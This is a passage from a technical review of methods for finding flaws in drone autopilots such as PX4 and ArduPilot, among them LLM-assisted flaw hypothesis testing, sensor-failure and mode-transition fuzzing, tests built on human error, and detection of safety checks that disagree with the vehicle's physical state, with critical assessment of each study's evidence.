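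That explanation fits the way the two autopilots work, but the comparison is based on the number of proposals, not confirmed flaws. If most of the 11 extra proposals for PX4 were wrong, using slices would mainly have created more work.

### An oracle for each hypothesis

A second language model, the tester, turns the hypothesis into a short Python program that flies a simulated vehicle. The program can do what a ground station operator can, such as upload a mission or change a parameter. IMF provides one set of simple functions that work with both autopilots, because one wrong field in a MAVLink message can silently invalidate a test.

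Before the flight, a language model checks whether the program tests the hypothesis. The tester produced a valid program for 36 of 50 sampled hypotheses on the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. In three of the other four cases, the program failed this check, and in the fourth the connection to the simulator timed out.

The third model, the log analyser, replaces a fixed oracle and determines whether the predicted failure occurred. For the home-altitude flaw, it would check whether the drone came close to its waypoint and the mission still failed to advance. For another hypothesis, it might check whether the autopilot accepted a command but never carried it out. Each hypothesis needs different evidence, so the model first selects the relevant log entries.

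It then reads the log in order and maintains a summary of the vehicle's state, including its position and velocity. Most consecutive entries in a flight log are nearly the same, so IMF calls the model again only after at least ten changes in the tracked values, which removes 97% of the calls.

Liang and colleagues evaluated the analyser on 50 logs, half of which contained a flaw. They compared it with a version without the hypothesis and with Dronlomaly, an earlier machine-learning tool that looks for unusual motion.

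| Method | Flaws found | False alarms | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log analyser | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| Log analyser without the hypothesis | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Dronlomaly | 4 | 15 | 21 |

Giving the model the hypothesis added only one correct detection but prevented eight false alarms, which eases the worry that a model told which failure to look for will report it too often. Dronlomaly's poor result is unsurprising, since a drone waiting beside its waypoint moves normally.

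The six misses are more concerning than they look, because the analyser had already detected all 25 flaws once. The 25 flawed logs came from repeated flights of confirmed cases, and the team had confirmed only cases that the analyser reported. Missing six the second time suggests that its verdicts vary between runs, or that the flaws do not show up equally clearly in every flight.

### From 428 candidates to 105 flaws

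In the main evaluation, the auditor proposed 428 flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot. Most did not survive:

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor proposes candidates | | 428 |
| IMF drops those that simulation cannot test | 235 | 193 |
| The log analyser rejects some after testing | 46 | 147 |
| Two experts reject others by hand | 40 | 107 |
| The team merges duplicates | 2 | 105 |

The 235 untested candidates, more than half of what the auditor proposed, depend on hardware such as cameras, camera mounts or winches. A simulator can show that the autopilot accepted a command for a winch, but not that the winch moved.

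Of the 147 flaws that IMF reported, 107 (73%) passed the experts' review. The experts examined only reported flaws, so nobody knows how many of the 46 candidates that IMF rejected were real. The analyser's misses on the 50 logs suggest that some were. The table also has no entry for candidates without a valid test. If the tester failed on 8% of all candidates, as it did in the sample, about 15 of the 193 would have gone untested, unless further attempts succeeded.

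Liang and colleagues sort the 105 flaws into four categories:

- **Command input handling (57):** The autopilot accepts a value it should reject, or loses or alters a valid one. ArduPilot, for instance, accepts a negative waiting time in a mission and then skips the wait.
- **Inconsistent state (29):** Parts of the software act on different versions of the same information, as in the home-altitude case.
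- **Departure from the MAVLink protocol (11):** PX4 reads one field of a command for waiting at a location as a heading, although the protocol gives the field another meaning. The drone may then wait for a heading that nobody requested.
- **Missing safeguards (8):** Some commands, for example, can send a drone towards restricted airspace because the software does not check the destination.

The largest category, with 57 cases, resembles the input validation bugs that RVFuzzer looks for, except that the bad values arrive in commands instead of parameters. The team warns that language models tend to report familiar patterns such as missing input checks, so the count may mean that such defects are common in autopilots or that GPT-5.4 is good at detecting them. The 29 cases of inconsistent state are better evidence for the method, since they depend on the connections between modules that the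 slices were built to expose.

Liang and colleagues also argue that no earlier tool could find the kinds of flaw that IMF found. They base this on how the other tools work and did not run them on the same code. The argument is convincing for the home-altitude flaw but weaker for bad input values, where the other tools' methods overlap with IMF's.

All these results depend on the models used. The auditor and the tester used GPT-5.4, and the log analyser used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. A newer model could propose different flaws and judge the logs differently, so the counts reflect the models as much as the two autopilots. The team expects better models to improve all three parts.

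### When the model is wrong

The experts rejected 40 reported flaws that test flights had not ruled out. Some came from misreading the protocol, such as treating an allowed special value as invalid. In others, the analyser overlooked a check elsewhere in the code that prevents the failure, or combined two code paths that can never run together because they require different flight modes. In other cases, it mistook a normal delay for a permanent failure, although later entries in the same log showed that the vehicle had completed the action.

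A simulated flight can correct only the last kind of mistake and some of the others. If the auditor misunderstands a command, the tester can write a program that tests for the wrong behaviour, and the log will show that the vehicle did not do it. Deciding whether the vehicle behaved wrongly still depends on someone's understanding of the command. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues used a written policy to settle this before testing began. IMF leaves the judgement until the end, when the two experts had to read 147 hypotheses and their logs.

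ADGFUZZ's results need less interpretation because a fall to the ground is hard to dispute, but a person still has to separate faults from the intended effects of an input. Developers therefore have to check the findings of both tools.

Developers have already had to respond to the volume of AI-written contributions. The notes of ArduPilot's *Dev Call April 20, 2026* (2026) record that about thirty AI-created pull requests (proposed code changes) had "bogged things down". The project began requiring approval for first-time contributors. PX4's rules on AI assistants state that "an AI cannot have flown your vehicle". They require people to reproduce a problem themselves before reporting it and forbid them to let a tool describe tests that did not take place.

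IMF's simulated flights meet part of that demand, since each reported flaw comes with a test that someone else can run. A language model that only reads code produces no such test, though it can still be useful for finding small mistakes. At a developer meeting in August 2026, an ArduPilot (2026) developer said AI was reporting many bugs in the files that describe flight controller hardware. Another developer thought the change under discussion could be merged with its small bugs, but the first wanted its author to fix them and hoped ordinary scripts could catch such errors earlier.

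*RisConFix* (2025) also uses language models, but to repair risky drone configurations automatically rather than to work on code. This would help with badly chosen parameters but not with the home-altitude flaw, in which the software reads the wrong copy of a value even though every setting can be correct.

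## Failures when flight modes change or operators intervene

The home-altitude flaw in PX4 appears only if the operator changes the home position while the drone is flying to a waypoint. The same command is harmless before takeoff. Many faults depend on timing in this way, so a test can miss them even if it uses the right input.

The timing of a sensor failure can matter just as much. *Avis* (Taylor, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault in how ArduPilot responds when the inertial sensors fail. The software flies the drone home using GPS, which is safe at normal altitudes because GPS measures height well enough for simple manoeuvres. At the end of a landing, GPS is too imprecise to guide a large change of altitude, and the drone can crash. If the software checked the altitude first, it could finish the landing instead.

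### Why visiting every mode is not enough

A state machine describes a system as a set of states and the permitted transitions between them. A simplified drone might have five modes and six transitions:

- Takeoff leads to Mission.
- Mission leads to Hold or Return.
- Hold leads to Mission or Return.
- Return leads to Land.

Suppose that when a drone switches from Hold to Return, the software changes the mode but keeps the old target, so the drone stays where it is. A tester flies Takeoff, Mission, Hold, Mission, Return and Land. This flight visits all five modes and everything works, but it never goes directly from Hold to Return. A second flight in which the operator commands Return during Hold would reveal the fault.

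A set of tests achieves "all-states coverage" if it visits every mode, and "all-transitions coverage" if it uses every transition between modes. *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation* (2022) compares 14 such criteria and ranks all-states coverage as the weakest.

Even all-transitions coverage leaves some of a real autopilot's behavior untested. ArduPilot's 25 Copter modes form 600 ordered pairs, although the software does not allow every change. The result of a change can also depend on the drone's height, which sensors are working, and how recently the mode last changed.

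### Avis: sensor failures around mode changes

Taylor and colleagues studied 215 bugs that users and developers reported for ArduPilot and PX4 between 2016 and 2019. Sensor failures triggered 20% of the bugs, but 40% of those that made a vehicle crash. The team built Avis to find such bugs in simulation.

Testing every possible failure is impractical. Seven sensors can fail in 2⁷ − 1 = 127 combinations. If the autopilot reads its sensors 1,000 times a second, there are 127,000 possible failures for every second of flight. Avis reduces the search by assuming that a given failure usually has the same effect throughout a mode, while a failure near a mode change is likely to affect different code. It searches in this order:

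1. Avis flies a mission without failures and records when the mode changes.
2. At the first mode change, it tries each combination of sensor failures in a separate simulated flight. It then does the same at the next mode change.
3. If a flight ends safely, Avis puts its mode changes in the queue, so that later flights can add more failures to the existing ones.
4. It also queues the moment after each one it has tested, so the search gradually spreads into the rest of each mode.

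Avis tests sensor failures at mode changes first, so if the mode changes at seconds 1, 2 and 4, it tests second 4 before second 3. It also skips tests that are probably redundant. When one sensor failure causes a crash, Avis does not add other failures at the same moment. It also treats backup sensors of the same type as interchangeable, which reduces the possible combinations of failures among three compasses from seven to five.

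Avis reports a flight if the software crashes, the drone hits something, or the flight differs too much from normal ones. For the last check, it compares the drone's position, acceleration and mode with those at the same moment in flights without failures. The total difference is

*d* = √(*p*² + *a*² + *m*²).

Here *m* is the number of transitions between the two modes. Avis scales the position difference *p* and the acceleration difference *a* so that the largest difference between normal flights equals the longest path through the modes. It reports a flight if *d* between that flight and each normal flight is larger than the largest *d* between any two normal flights.

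Suppose the longest path has four transitions and normal flights are never more than 2 metres apart. A drone that is 5 metres from every normal flight has a *p* of 5 × 4/2 = 10. Two normal flights can differ by at most √(4² + 4² + 4²), or about 6.9, so Avis reports the drone. This check needs no written policies, but it assumes that the normal flights are correct, so Avis will not report a faulty transition that also occurs in them without causing a crash.

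The team compared Avis with random failures and with Bayesian fault injection, a method from self-driving cars that uses machine learning to predict which failures are dangerous. They also built a stronger "stratified" version of the Bayesian method, which considers failures in Avis's order. Each method ran for two hours per mission on a simulated quadcopter. The table gives the number of unsafe situations each one found:

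| Method | Takeoff | Manual flight | Waypoints | Landing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avis | 60 | 37 | 44 | 24 | 165 |
| Stratified Bayesian | 4 | 32 | 35 | 1 | 70 |
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

(The stratified method's counts add up to 72, but the paper gives its total as 70.)

Nearly all of Avis's lead over the stratified method came from takeoff and landing. These phases are short, so the Bayesian model had few examples to learn from. The original Bayesian method did badly mainly because it took about ten seconds to assess each possible failure, so in two hours it could not get through even one second of flight.

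Several unsafe situations can have the same cause, so the number of bugs is a better measure than the number of unsafe situations. Avis found ten new bugs, and the stratified method found four of them. According to the team's list, five of the ten caused crashes, three made the drone fly away, and two prevented takeoff. Developers had confirmed two of the ten bugs when the paper appeared.

Avis also found all five known bugs that the team had put back into the code, each within 21 simulated flights. The stratified method found two of them. One bug it missed required two sensor failures, and the drone could handle either failure by itself.

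Avis tests only failures in which a sensor stops working, reports that it has failed and never recovers. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong readings could cause other faults. The test flights also had calm weather and no obstacles except the restricted area in one mission.

### SaFUZZ: operator commands at different moments

Some drones run a mission program on top of the autopilot, so two state machines must stay synchronized, and a human pilot can override both. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) present SaFUZZ, a fuzzer for such systems, in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. They applied it to Drone Response, their own search-and-rescue system, which runs on PX4.

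Experts first write a test specification that lists which PX4 modes are valid in each state of the mission program, which commands to send, and which conditions to vary, such as wind, GPS noise, throttle position and the settings of the geofence, a virtual boundary for the drone. SaFUZZ flies a simulated mission until the drone reaches the chosen state and mode, waits for a random delay drawn from a short, medium or long range, and sends the command.

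A decision tree then classifies the result. A drone can fail even if it completes its mission, for example by continuing to its destination after the pilot switches to position mode, when it should stop and hover. The tree marks a test as invalid if the drone never reached the required state, or if the delay was so long that the drone was in a different state when the command arrived. The team spent about six hours building the tree and another hour or two correcting it after false alarms.

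To explain the failures, SaFUZZ groups similar ones, picks examples from each group, and repeats them under varied conditions. It looks for the fewest conditions that together produce the failure and shows them as a fault tree, a diagram linking a failure to its possible causes.

In one case, the system ignored a pilot who tried to take control during takeoff. Chambers and colleagues ran 20 tests for each range of delays:

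| Delay | Tests in which the system ignored the pilot |
|---|---|
| 0.05–1 second | 100% |
| 1–5 seconds | 65% |
| 5–10 seconds | 0% |

The delay mattered because PX4 switched during takeoff from Stabilized mode to Offboard mode, in which it follows setpoints from the mission program. The system ignored every request in Stabilized mode and accepted every request in Offboard mode. A tester who always waited more than five seconds would have missed the fault, and the developers had not known about it.

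The main evaluation ran 11,160 simulated flights over 248 hours, and 77 failed. SaFUZZ reduced these to 11 cases, which the team reviewed with the system's lead software architect. Seven were faults in changes of state or mode, one was a PX4 fault unrelated to such changes, and three were false alarms. The false alarms occurred because the decision tree did not account for PX4 reporting some hover commands as position mode. One of the seven faults came from a missing requirement. The system ignored a return command during takeoff, and the team concluded that it should land instead.

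The researchers then tested six of the eight real cases on a physical six-rotor drone. They left out one because they could not control the GPS conditions outdoors and another because it risked a crash. Four of the six faults reappeared. In one flight, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. The two faults that did not reappear both involved geofences, which the team believes the simulator models poorly.

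The developers had found only one of the eight faults during 18 months of ordinary development, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence that SaFUZZ finds problems that normal testing misses. However, the team tested only one system, which it had built itself. It also did not compare SaFUZZ with random commands or another fuzzer, so it is unclear how much the specifications contributed.

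### HIFuzz: human mistakes as test inputs

In spring 2023, one of the same group's drones crossed a geofence, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, well above the legal limit of 400 feet. The pilot had not configured a response to the geofence and had left the throttle in the wrong position. Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024), in *HIFuzz*, call it shortsighted to blame the operator for such accidents. Their method treats human mistakes as inputs that a system should be able to handle, and tests them at three levels:

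1. **Simulated people:** A program imitates the pilot's actions while a simulated drone flies.
2. **Real people, simulated drone:** People use a real radio controller, and a phone app tells them when to perform each action.
3. **Physical flights:** After fixing a problem and reviewing the risks, the team repeats the test outdoors.

At the first level, the team ran 700 tests from a space of about 160,000 configurations. The program flagged flights that climbed too high, lasted too long, landed too fast or did not finish. The team then grouped similar results and selected 29 tests for the second level.

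Two researchers flew these tests, and four reviewers judged 19 of them problematic and 10 acceptable. The reviewers initially disagreed about 12 of the tests. In three tests, for example, the pilot used the switch that should stop the motors. One drone landed immediately, one returned home, and one crashed after its autonomous software competed with the pilot for control. The reviewers eventually counted the return home as a problem too, because it was not what the pilot asked for.

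The second level also showed that some drones changed mode without alerting the pilot and others ignored the pilot's commands. Chambers and colleagues compare this struggle for control to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

However, the people at this level made mistakes because they were told to. Their flights can show how a drone responds to an action and how the result looks to a pilot, but not how often pilots would make the mistake on their own.

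PX4 required the throttle to be fully down before takeoff, but a pilot who took control later needed it in the middle, or the drone would drop. The team had therefore asked pilots to move the throttle during takeoff, when they might be supervising several drones. In the field, pilots nearly always remembered to do this, but they often put the throttle in slightly the wrong position. The team changed the software so that the drone could take off with the throttle in the middle, which removed the step that led to this mistake. They also added a warning for wrong positions.

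The team had completed only one test at the third level when the paper appeared. That test confirmed that a fix worked but revealed no new fault, so there is little evidence yet about what this level adds. Physical flights can still be necessary. An earlier bug affected about one in seven of the team's real takeoffs but never appeared in simulation. A tester could easily miss it even in physical flights, because ten takeoffs would all succeed about 21% of the time.

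### Software bug, operator's mistake or misleading interface

*FleetScape* (2026) explains that researchers use the term "mode error" when a system behaves contrary to the operator's expectations. The term applies whether the software, the operator or the interface was at fault.

In a 2019 accident in England, the software worked as designed. Interference with a survey drone's compass made it switch to a mode that holds altitude but lets the drone drift with the wind. The pilot repeatedly selected return-to-home, which was unavailable in this mode, and never used the manual controls, which would have worked. The drone hit the roof of a house 75 seconds after the compass error. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended in *DJI M600 Pro* (2020) that operators practise emergencies regularly. The report does not discuss whether the controller indicated that return-to-home was unavailable,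 so the interface may also have contributed.

By contrast, an operator can misunderstand what the drone is doing without having made a mistake. Liang and colleagues found a timing fault in PX4 that can make the drone display Hold mode while its navigation target is still the next waypoint, so a pilot may wrongly expect it to stay in place.

The 2006 crash of a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, in Arizona involved all three kinds of failure. The aircraft had two nearly identical control consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the other. A lever that had controlled the camera's iris on that console now controlled the engine's fuel valve, and its position, normal for the camera, shut off the fuel.

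A checklist required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer, but he did not use it. He later said he had been in a "hurry", according to the accident report extract in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. An alarm sounded when the engine stopped, but the system used the same tone for every warning, and a technician thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The second console's main display did not show the engine data.

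The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. The findings in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) make it possible to separate the failures by asking what would have prevented or limited each one:

| Failure | Type | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot's console froze, as it had before | System fault | Find and repair the cause |
| The pilot skipped the checklist | Operator's mistake | Training and supervision |
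| One lever had two functions | Misleading interface | Block the transfer if the levers do not match |
| All warnings used the same tone | Misleading interface | Give engine failure a distinct warning |

The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor as the probable cause, and listed the frozen consoles as a contributing factor. But it also concluded that giving one lever two functions could be unsafe, and asked for a redesign. The engine of a similar US Coast Guard aircraft had stopped in the same way in 2004, although that crew restarted it. Because two crews made the same mistake, the design was probably part of the problem. If the system had blocked the transfer of control while the lever positions differed, skipping the checklist would not have stopped the engine.

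## Safety checks that disagree with the physical world

The Predator B's alarm sounded when the engine stopped, but the crew misunderstood it. Software can also fail earlier, when the code that should detect an emergency incorrectly determines what is happening to the vehicle. Autopilots contain many safety checks meant to detect crashes, free fall, lost thrust or contact with the ground, and respond by stopping the motors, opening a parachute or changing how the vehicle flies.

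*Cyber-Physical Inconsistency Vulnerability Identification for Safety Checks in Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Kate and colleagues, 2020) defines a cyber-physical inconsistency as a disagreement between a safety check and the vehicle's real condition. The paper calls a missed accident an under-approximation, because the check treats too few states as dangerous, and a false alarm an over-approximation, because it treats too many as dangerous.

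They think these inconsistencies arise because a typical check compares a few readings with fixed numbers, while real danger depends on many quantities at once and has no exact threshold. An obstacle or a gust of wind can cause an inconsistency even in a vehicle with default settings, whereas RVFuzzer's bugs appear only after someone changes a parameter.

*Cyber-Physical Specification Mismatches* (2018) describes Hynger, an earlier tool based on a related idea. Hynger runs models of embedded systems, such as a voltage converter and a fuel controller, and infers statements that held throughout the runs. It uses these statements to look for mismatches between the software and the physical system.

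Bad sensor data can also produce false alarms. Choi and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the anti-stall system acted on erroneous readings. In the forum thread *Flight Termination triggered due to attitude failure*, a PX4 user reports that the software cut a drone's motors in mid-air because its estimated tilt had passed a limit, although the drone had not visibly tilted. The user did not know why the estimate was wrong. Choi and colleagues' method instead covers cases in which the sensors work and the surroundings expose the fault.

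### The ArduCopter crash check

ArduCopter's crash check stops the motors after a crash to limit further damage. In the simplified version that Choi and colleagues analyse, the software concludes that the drone has crashed if all of these conditions hold for two seconds without a break:

- The motors are armed, and the software has not registered a landing.
- The drone is not in Acro or Flip mode.
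- Its acceleration is below 3 metres per second squared.
- Its lean angle differs from the target angle by more than 30 degrees.

The code runs 400 times a second, and a timer returns to zero whenever a condition fails.

Together, the conditions describe a drone that has come to rest at the wrong angle. They fit a head-on collision with a heavy object, where the drone stops, cannot level itself, and stays that way until the timer runs out. A drone that hits a lighter object at an angle may instead bounce away, which can push its acceleration above the limit and reset the timer. Even if the drone is briefly still, the next impact may come before two seconds have passed.

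Choi and colleagues found two missed crashes of this kind. Their published cost values imply that the timer reached only about 0.23 seconds in one and 0.28 seconds in the other.

Requiring every condition to be met at once helps prevent false alarms. A gust may tilt a drone by more than 30 degrees, for instance, but the drone usually recovers within two seconds. But the check misses a crash if even one condition isn't met, so each added condition creates another way to miss one.

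ArduPilot's *Crash Check* still lists the same conditions and adds that internal checks on speed and lean angle may also apply. Other autopilots use similar rules. According to Bitcraze's *Crash Handling*, the small Crazyflie drone can count as crashed after tilting at a large angle for a long time.

### Turning the check into a cyber cost

Choi and colleagues search for inconsistencies by first measuring how close a check is to reporting an accident. A user lists the emergency responses in the code, such as the function that stops the motors. A program analysis then works backwards from each response to collect the conditions that decide whether it runs.

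Comparisons of size become numbers that the search can raise or lower. If *a* is the acceleration, *α* the angle error and *t* the time on the timer, the crash check gives three of them:

- *d*₁ = 3 − *a*
- *d*₂ = *α* − 30
- *d*₃ = *t* − 2

Each number is positive when its condition for a crash holds by a margin. The remaining conditions, such as armed motors and the flight mode, have no useful measure of distance, so every test must satisfy them.

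The three numbers form the cyber cost. The goal is to lower them when searching for missed crashes and to raise them when searching for false alarms. They cannot show whether the drone has really crashed, so a second measure is needed for that.

### A virtual vehicle that never hits anything

To detect real crashes, Choi and colleagues compare the simulated drone with a virtual copy that receives the same targets in a world without wind or obstacles. If the simulated drone hits a wall, the virtual copy keeps flying and their paths diverge. A tester could instead define a crash by setting limits on the simulated drone's speed and angle, but this would use one set of range checks to test another, and both could make the same mistakes.

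The virtual vehicle consists of two equations:

*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu*

*y* = *Cx* + *Du*

Here *x* is the vehicle's present state, *u* contains the targets from the navigation code, *x*′ is the next state, and *y* is the output. The matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* determine how the vehicle responds. If the state is a single position and *A* and *B* are both 0.5, a vehicle at 8 metres with a target of 10 metres moves to 9 metres, then to 9.5.

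The team finds the matrices by system identification, which fits the equations to logs of earlier flights. The fitted equations describe both the controller and the vehicle's motion, which the fast program in UAVConfigFuzzer leaves out. A drone responds differently when it lands than when it follows a mission, so each flight mode has its own matrices. A state machine, which took a few hours to build by hand, switches between them.

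The physical cost is the gap between the two vehicles. For each state variable *i*, such as a position or a velocity,

*p*ᵢ = |*RV*ᵢ − *VRV*ᵢ|,

where *RV* is the simulated robotic vehicle and *VRV* the virtual one. If a weighted sum of these gaps exceeds a threshold, the method counts an accident.

In an invented example, a drone flying east at 4 metres per second reaches an obstacle. Two and a half seconds later, the virtual drone is 10 metres past the obstacle and still flying at 4 metres per second. The table shows how the two gaps combine for a drone that stopped against the obstacle, one that bounced off and is heading west, and one that missed it but met a gust. Both gaps have a weight of 1, and the threshold is 5.

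| | Stopped | Bounced | Gust only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Angle error | 50° | 35° | 10° |
| Time on the timer | 2.4 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cyber cost (*d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃) | (2.5, 20, 0.4) | (−2, 5, −2) | (1, −20, −2) |
| Position past the obstacle | 0 m | −3 m | 9 m |
| Eastward speed | 0 m/s | −2 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Physical cost | 10 + 4 = 14 | 13 + 6 = 19 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
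| Crash check reports | crash | no crash | no crash |
| Virtual vehicle indicates | crash | crash | no crash |

The check's and the virtual vehicle's results differ only for the drone that bounced, so this is a missed accident. In a false alarm, every cyber cost would be high enough to trigger the check, but the physical cost would be below the threshold.

### Searching with goals that conflict

The test program can vary inputs such as the wind, the air pressure, and the position, weight and friction of obstacles. It first samples each input and drops those that barely affect the costs. For example, ambient light matters little in a test that doesn't involve a vision sensor.

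The remaining inputs may improve one cost while worsening another. Lower cyber costs are better because the search is looking for a missed crash. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a head-on collision has cyber costs of (1, 3, 0) and a collision at an angle has (3, 2, 0), so the head-on collision is better on the first cost and worse on the second.

Adding up the costs would favour the head-on collision, with a total of 4 against 5 for the angled collision. If the second cost counted three times as much, the angled collision would have the lower total, 9 against 10. The outcome would depend on weights that nobody has a good way to choose.

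Pareto dominance avoids this choice. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every cost and better on at least one. A collision with costs of (1, 2, 0) would dominate both of those above. Neither of those two dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The full comparison also includes the physical costs.

The search puts every result that no other result dominates on level 1, then puts the undominated results among the rest on level 2, and so on. To score a result, it scales the average physical cost to between 0 and 1 and subtracts it from the level number. Lower scores are better. Two results on level 1 with scaled averages of 0.8 and 0.3 would score 0.2 and 0.7, and a result on level 2 with a scaled average of 0.9 would score 1.1. A larger average therefore improves a result's rank within its level, but even a severe collision cannot rank above a result on a better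 level. When the search looks for false alarms, it adds the average instead.

A genetic algorithm, the kind of search that LGDFuzzer uses, then produces new tests from those with the best scores. To choose each parent, it picks two tests at random and keeps the better one. With 100 tests per generation, 50 parents would produce 100 new tests, and the algorithm would keep the best 100 of these 150 tests. The team chose this method over gradient descent, which follows the local slope of a cost, because the costs do not change smoothly. When they sampled 40,000 test conditions for one simulated drone, the results formed many ridges and what may be sudden jumps, where gradient descent can get stuck.

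### What the search found

Choi and colleagues tested four control programs: ArduCopter, ArduPlane, ArduPilot's rover software and PX4. They count eight vehicles, six simulated and two real, although the real ones are the same models as two of the simulated ones. The search found ten inconsistencies, five of each form:

| Software | Safety check | Cases | Form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
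| ArduCopter | Crash | 2 | missed accident | Further collisions |
| ArduCopter | Crash | 1 | false alarm | Motors stop and the drone drops |
| ArduCopter | Thrust loss | 1 | false alarm | Sudden acceleration and drift |
| ArduCopter | Loss of control | 1 | false alarm | Parachute opens in normal flight |
| PX4 | Free fall | 1 | false alarm | Emergency alert in normal flight |
| PX4 | Ground contact | 1 | missed accident | Drone bounces and leaves its route |
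| PX4 | Landing | 1 | false alarm | Unexpected landing |
| Rover | Crash | 2 | missed accident | Rover keeps driving |

The paper attributes the ten cases to all four programs, but its list contains none from ArduPlane. Within each of the two pairs in the table, the same check fails in the same direction under different collisions, so the ten cases cover eight combinations of check and direction of failure.

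PX4's missed ground contact resembles the ArduCopter crashes. The check requires little vertical movement, but a hard impact makes the drone bounce too fast to meet that condition. The rover's check detects a collision when the vehicle is driving its motors without moving. It missed a collision with a light object, which Choi and colleagues point out could be a child, because the rover kept pushing the object along.

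A false alarm from ArduCopter's thrust-loss check can create an emergency. A brief gust met all of the check's conditions, so the software raised motor power to make up for thrust the drone had not lost. By then the gust was over, and the extra power drove the drone away from the position it was holding.

Each search took between 1.6 and 4.6 hours. The genetic algorithm found all ten inconsistencies, while gradient descent and random search each found two. Random search used as many simulated runs as the genetic algorithm, and the gradient descent result is the best of several attempts.

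The margin is large, but the comparison favours the genetic algorithm because it includes only the ten cases that the algorithm had found, which guaranteed the algorithm a perfect score. Another method might have found inconsistencies outside this list.

In the team's figures, the genetic algorithm moved at least one cost the wrong way in six of the ten cases, which contradicts their explanation that the result came from moving every cost in the desired direction. Random search improved every cost for both of the ArduCopter crashes it missed. How far the important costs moved seems to have mattered more than whether all of them improved.

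In four of the five cases, the physical cost started high and then barely changed or rose only modestly. In these cases, the search seems to have found missed accidents by starting with a collision that already produced a large gap between the vehicles, then mostly changing the readings that the check relied on.

### The claim of no false positives

Choi and colleagues say their method has no false positives because it reports an inconsistency only after confirming it in a realistic simulator. Confirmation means that the safety check and the simulated vehicle disagree during a run, so the claim depends on the simulator, the fitted model and the threshold.

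The paper describes physical tests of three of the ten cases. In one, a quadcopter wrongly detected thrust loss after an artificial gust. The team had added code that made it land immediately, so that it would not accelerate out of control. In the other two, a rover hit weighted boxes and kept driving, glancing off a heavy one and pushing a light one along. The glancing collision happened at a somewhat different angle from the simulated one, which suggests that the fault does not depend on one exact set of conditions.

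The evidence for the other seven cases comes from simulation. It is useful but does not confirm them, since two of the six simulated failures that Chambers and colleagues tested outdoors did not recur. Simulated results can also vary between runs. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), a study of drones avoiding obstacles, borderline tests passed in some runs and failed in others. Choi and colleagues do not say how often each of their ten cases recurs under the same conditions.

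The virtual vehicle adds its own errors. If its equations are derived from ordinary flights, they may predict a violent manoeuvre poorly, and the virtual and real vehicles could diverge without any accident.

Another problem is that the simulated and virtual drones receive the same targets, which the navigation code computes partly from the simulated drone's progress. Some autopilots, including ArduPilot with its repaired waypoint code, hold the target back when a drone falls behind. If a collision stopped the simulated drone, the target could stop too, and the virtual drone would settle near it, leaving a gap between the drones much smaller than the 10 metres in the invented example. The method might then miss a real accident or, if the safety check had correctly reported it, wrongly label that report a false alarm.

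The threshold looks safer, at least for the reported cases. The final physical costs range from 0.06 to 0.23 for the false alarms and from 0.76 to 1.53 for the missed accidents, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0.23 and 0.76 would not change how any of the ten cases is classified. Choi and colleagues also plot a wide gap between crashes and normal flights.

Part of this gap may come from the search, which looks for false alarms with low physical costs and missed accidents with high ones. A drone that scrapes a branch and flies on could fall between the two. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* labelled flights by hand for a more precise assessment, instead of using a fixed limit from earlier work of 1.5 metres from any obstacle.

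The two missed ArduCopter crashes are clear faults only if the crash check should cover mid-air collisions, and even a perfect simulation could not settle that. ArduPilot describes the check as a response for a drone that is "likely out of control and has hit the ground", and says that the parachute logic normally acts earlier, as the drone falls. A drone that bounces off a wall may still be in the air. Choi and colleagues argue that the software should stop the motors or release a parachute to prevent further damage. But stopping the motors would make the drone fall, which could be worse if it was about to recover.

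The documentation does not settle this. In the forum thread *Does Ardupilot cut motor(s) when model crashes?*, abenn1 points out that none of the listed conditions prevents the check from acting in the air. The rover cases avoid the problem, because stopping the motors of a rover that has hit something is unlikely to do further harm. Physical tests also support these cases, which makes them the strongest examples of missed accidents.

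Choi and colleagues say that nobody can count the inconsistencies their method misses, because exploring all the possible conditions in a simulator would take too long.

### Whether better thresholds would solve the problem

When a check fails because a number in it is wrong, Choi and colleagues "highly doubt" that changing the number would produce a sound and practical solution. They say that raising the crash check's time limit to 20 seconds might remove all false alarms, but the damage would be done before the software responded.

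Shorter limits have the opposite problem. Suppose one drone tumbles for one second between two impacts, while another takes 1.5 seconds to recover from a gust. Detecting the collision requires a time limit of one second or less, but ignoring the gust requires a limit above 1.5 seconds, so no single limit can do both.

A free-fall check also has to act quickly. Without air resistance, a falling drone drops about 0.4 metres in 0.3 seconds, 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two, so a check that waited two seconds to confirm the fall would be useless at the height of a house. The version of PX4 that the team tested waited 0.3 seconds, and it wrongly classified a brief drop of about 2 metres, from which the drone recovered, as free fall.

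These examples show why a single threshold can fail, but the team did not test whether different values would have prevented any of the ten cases. Documentation and user reports provide some evidence for and against this.

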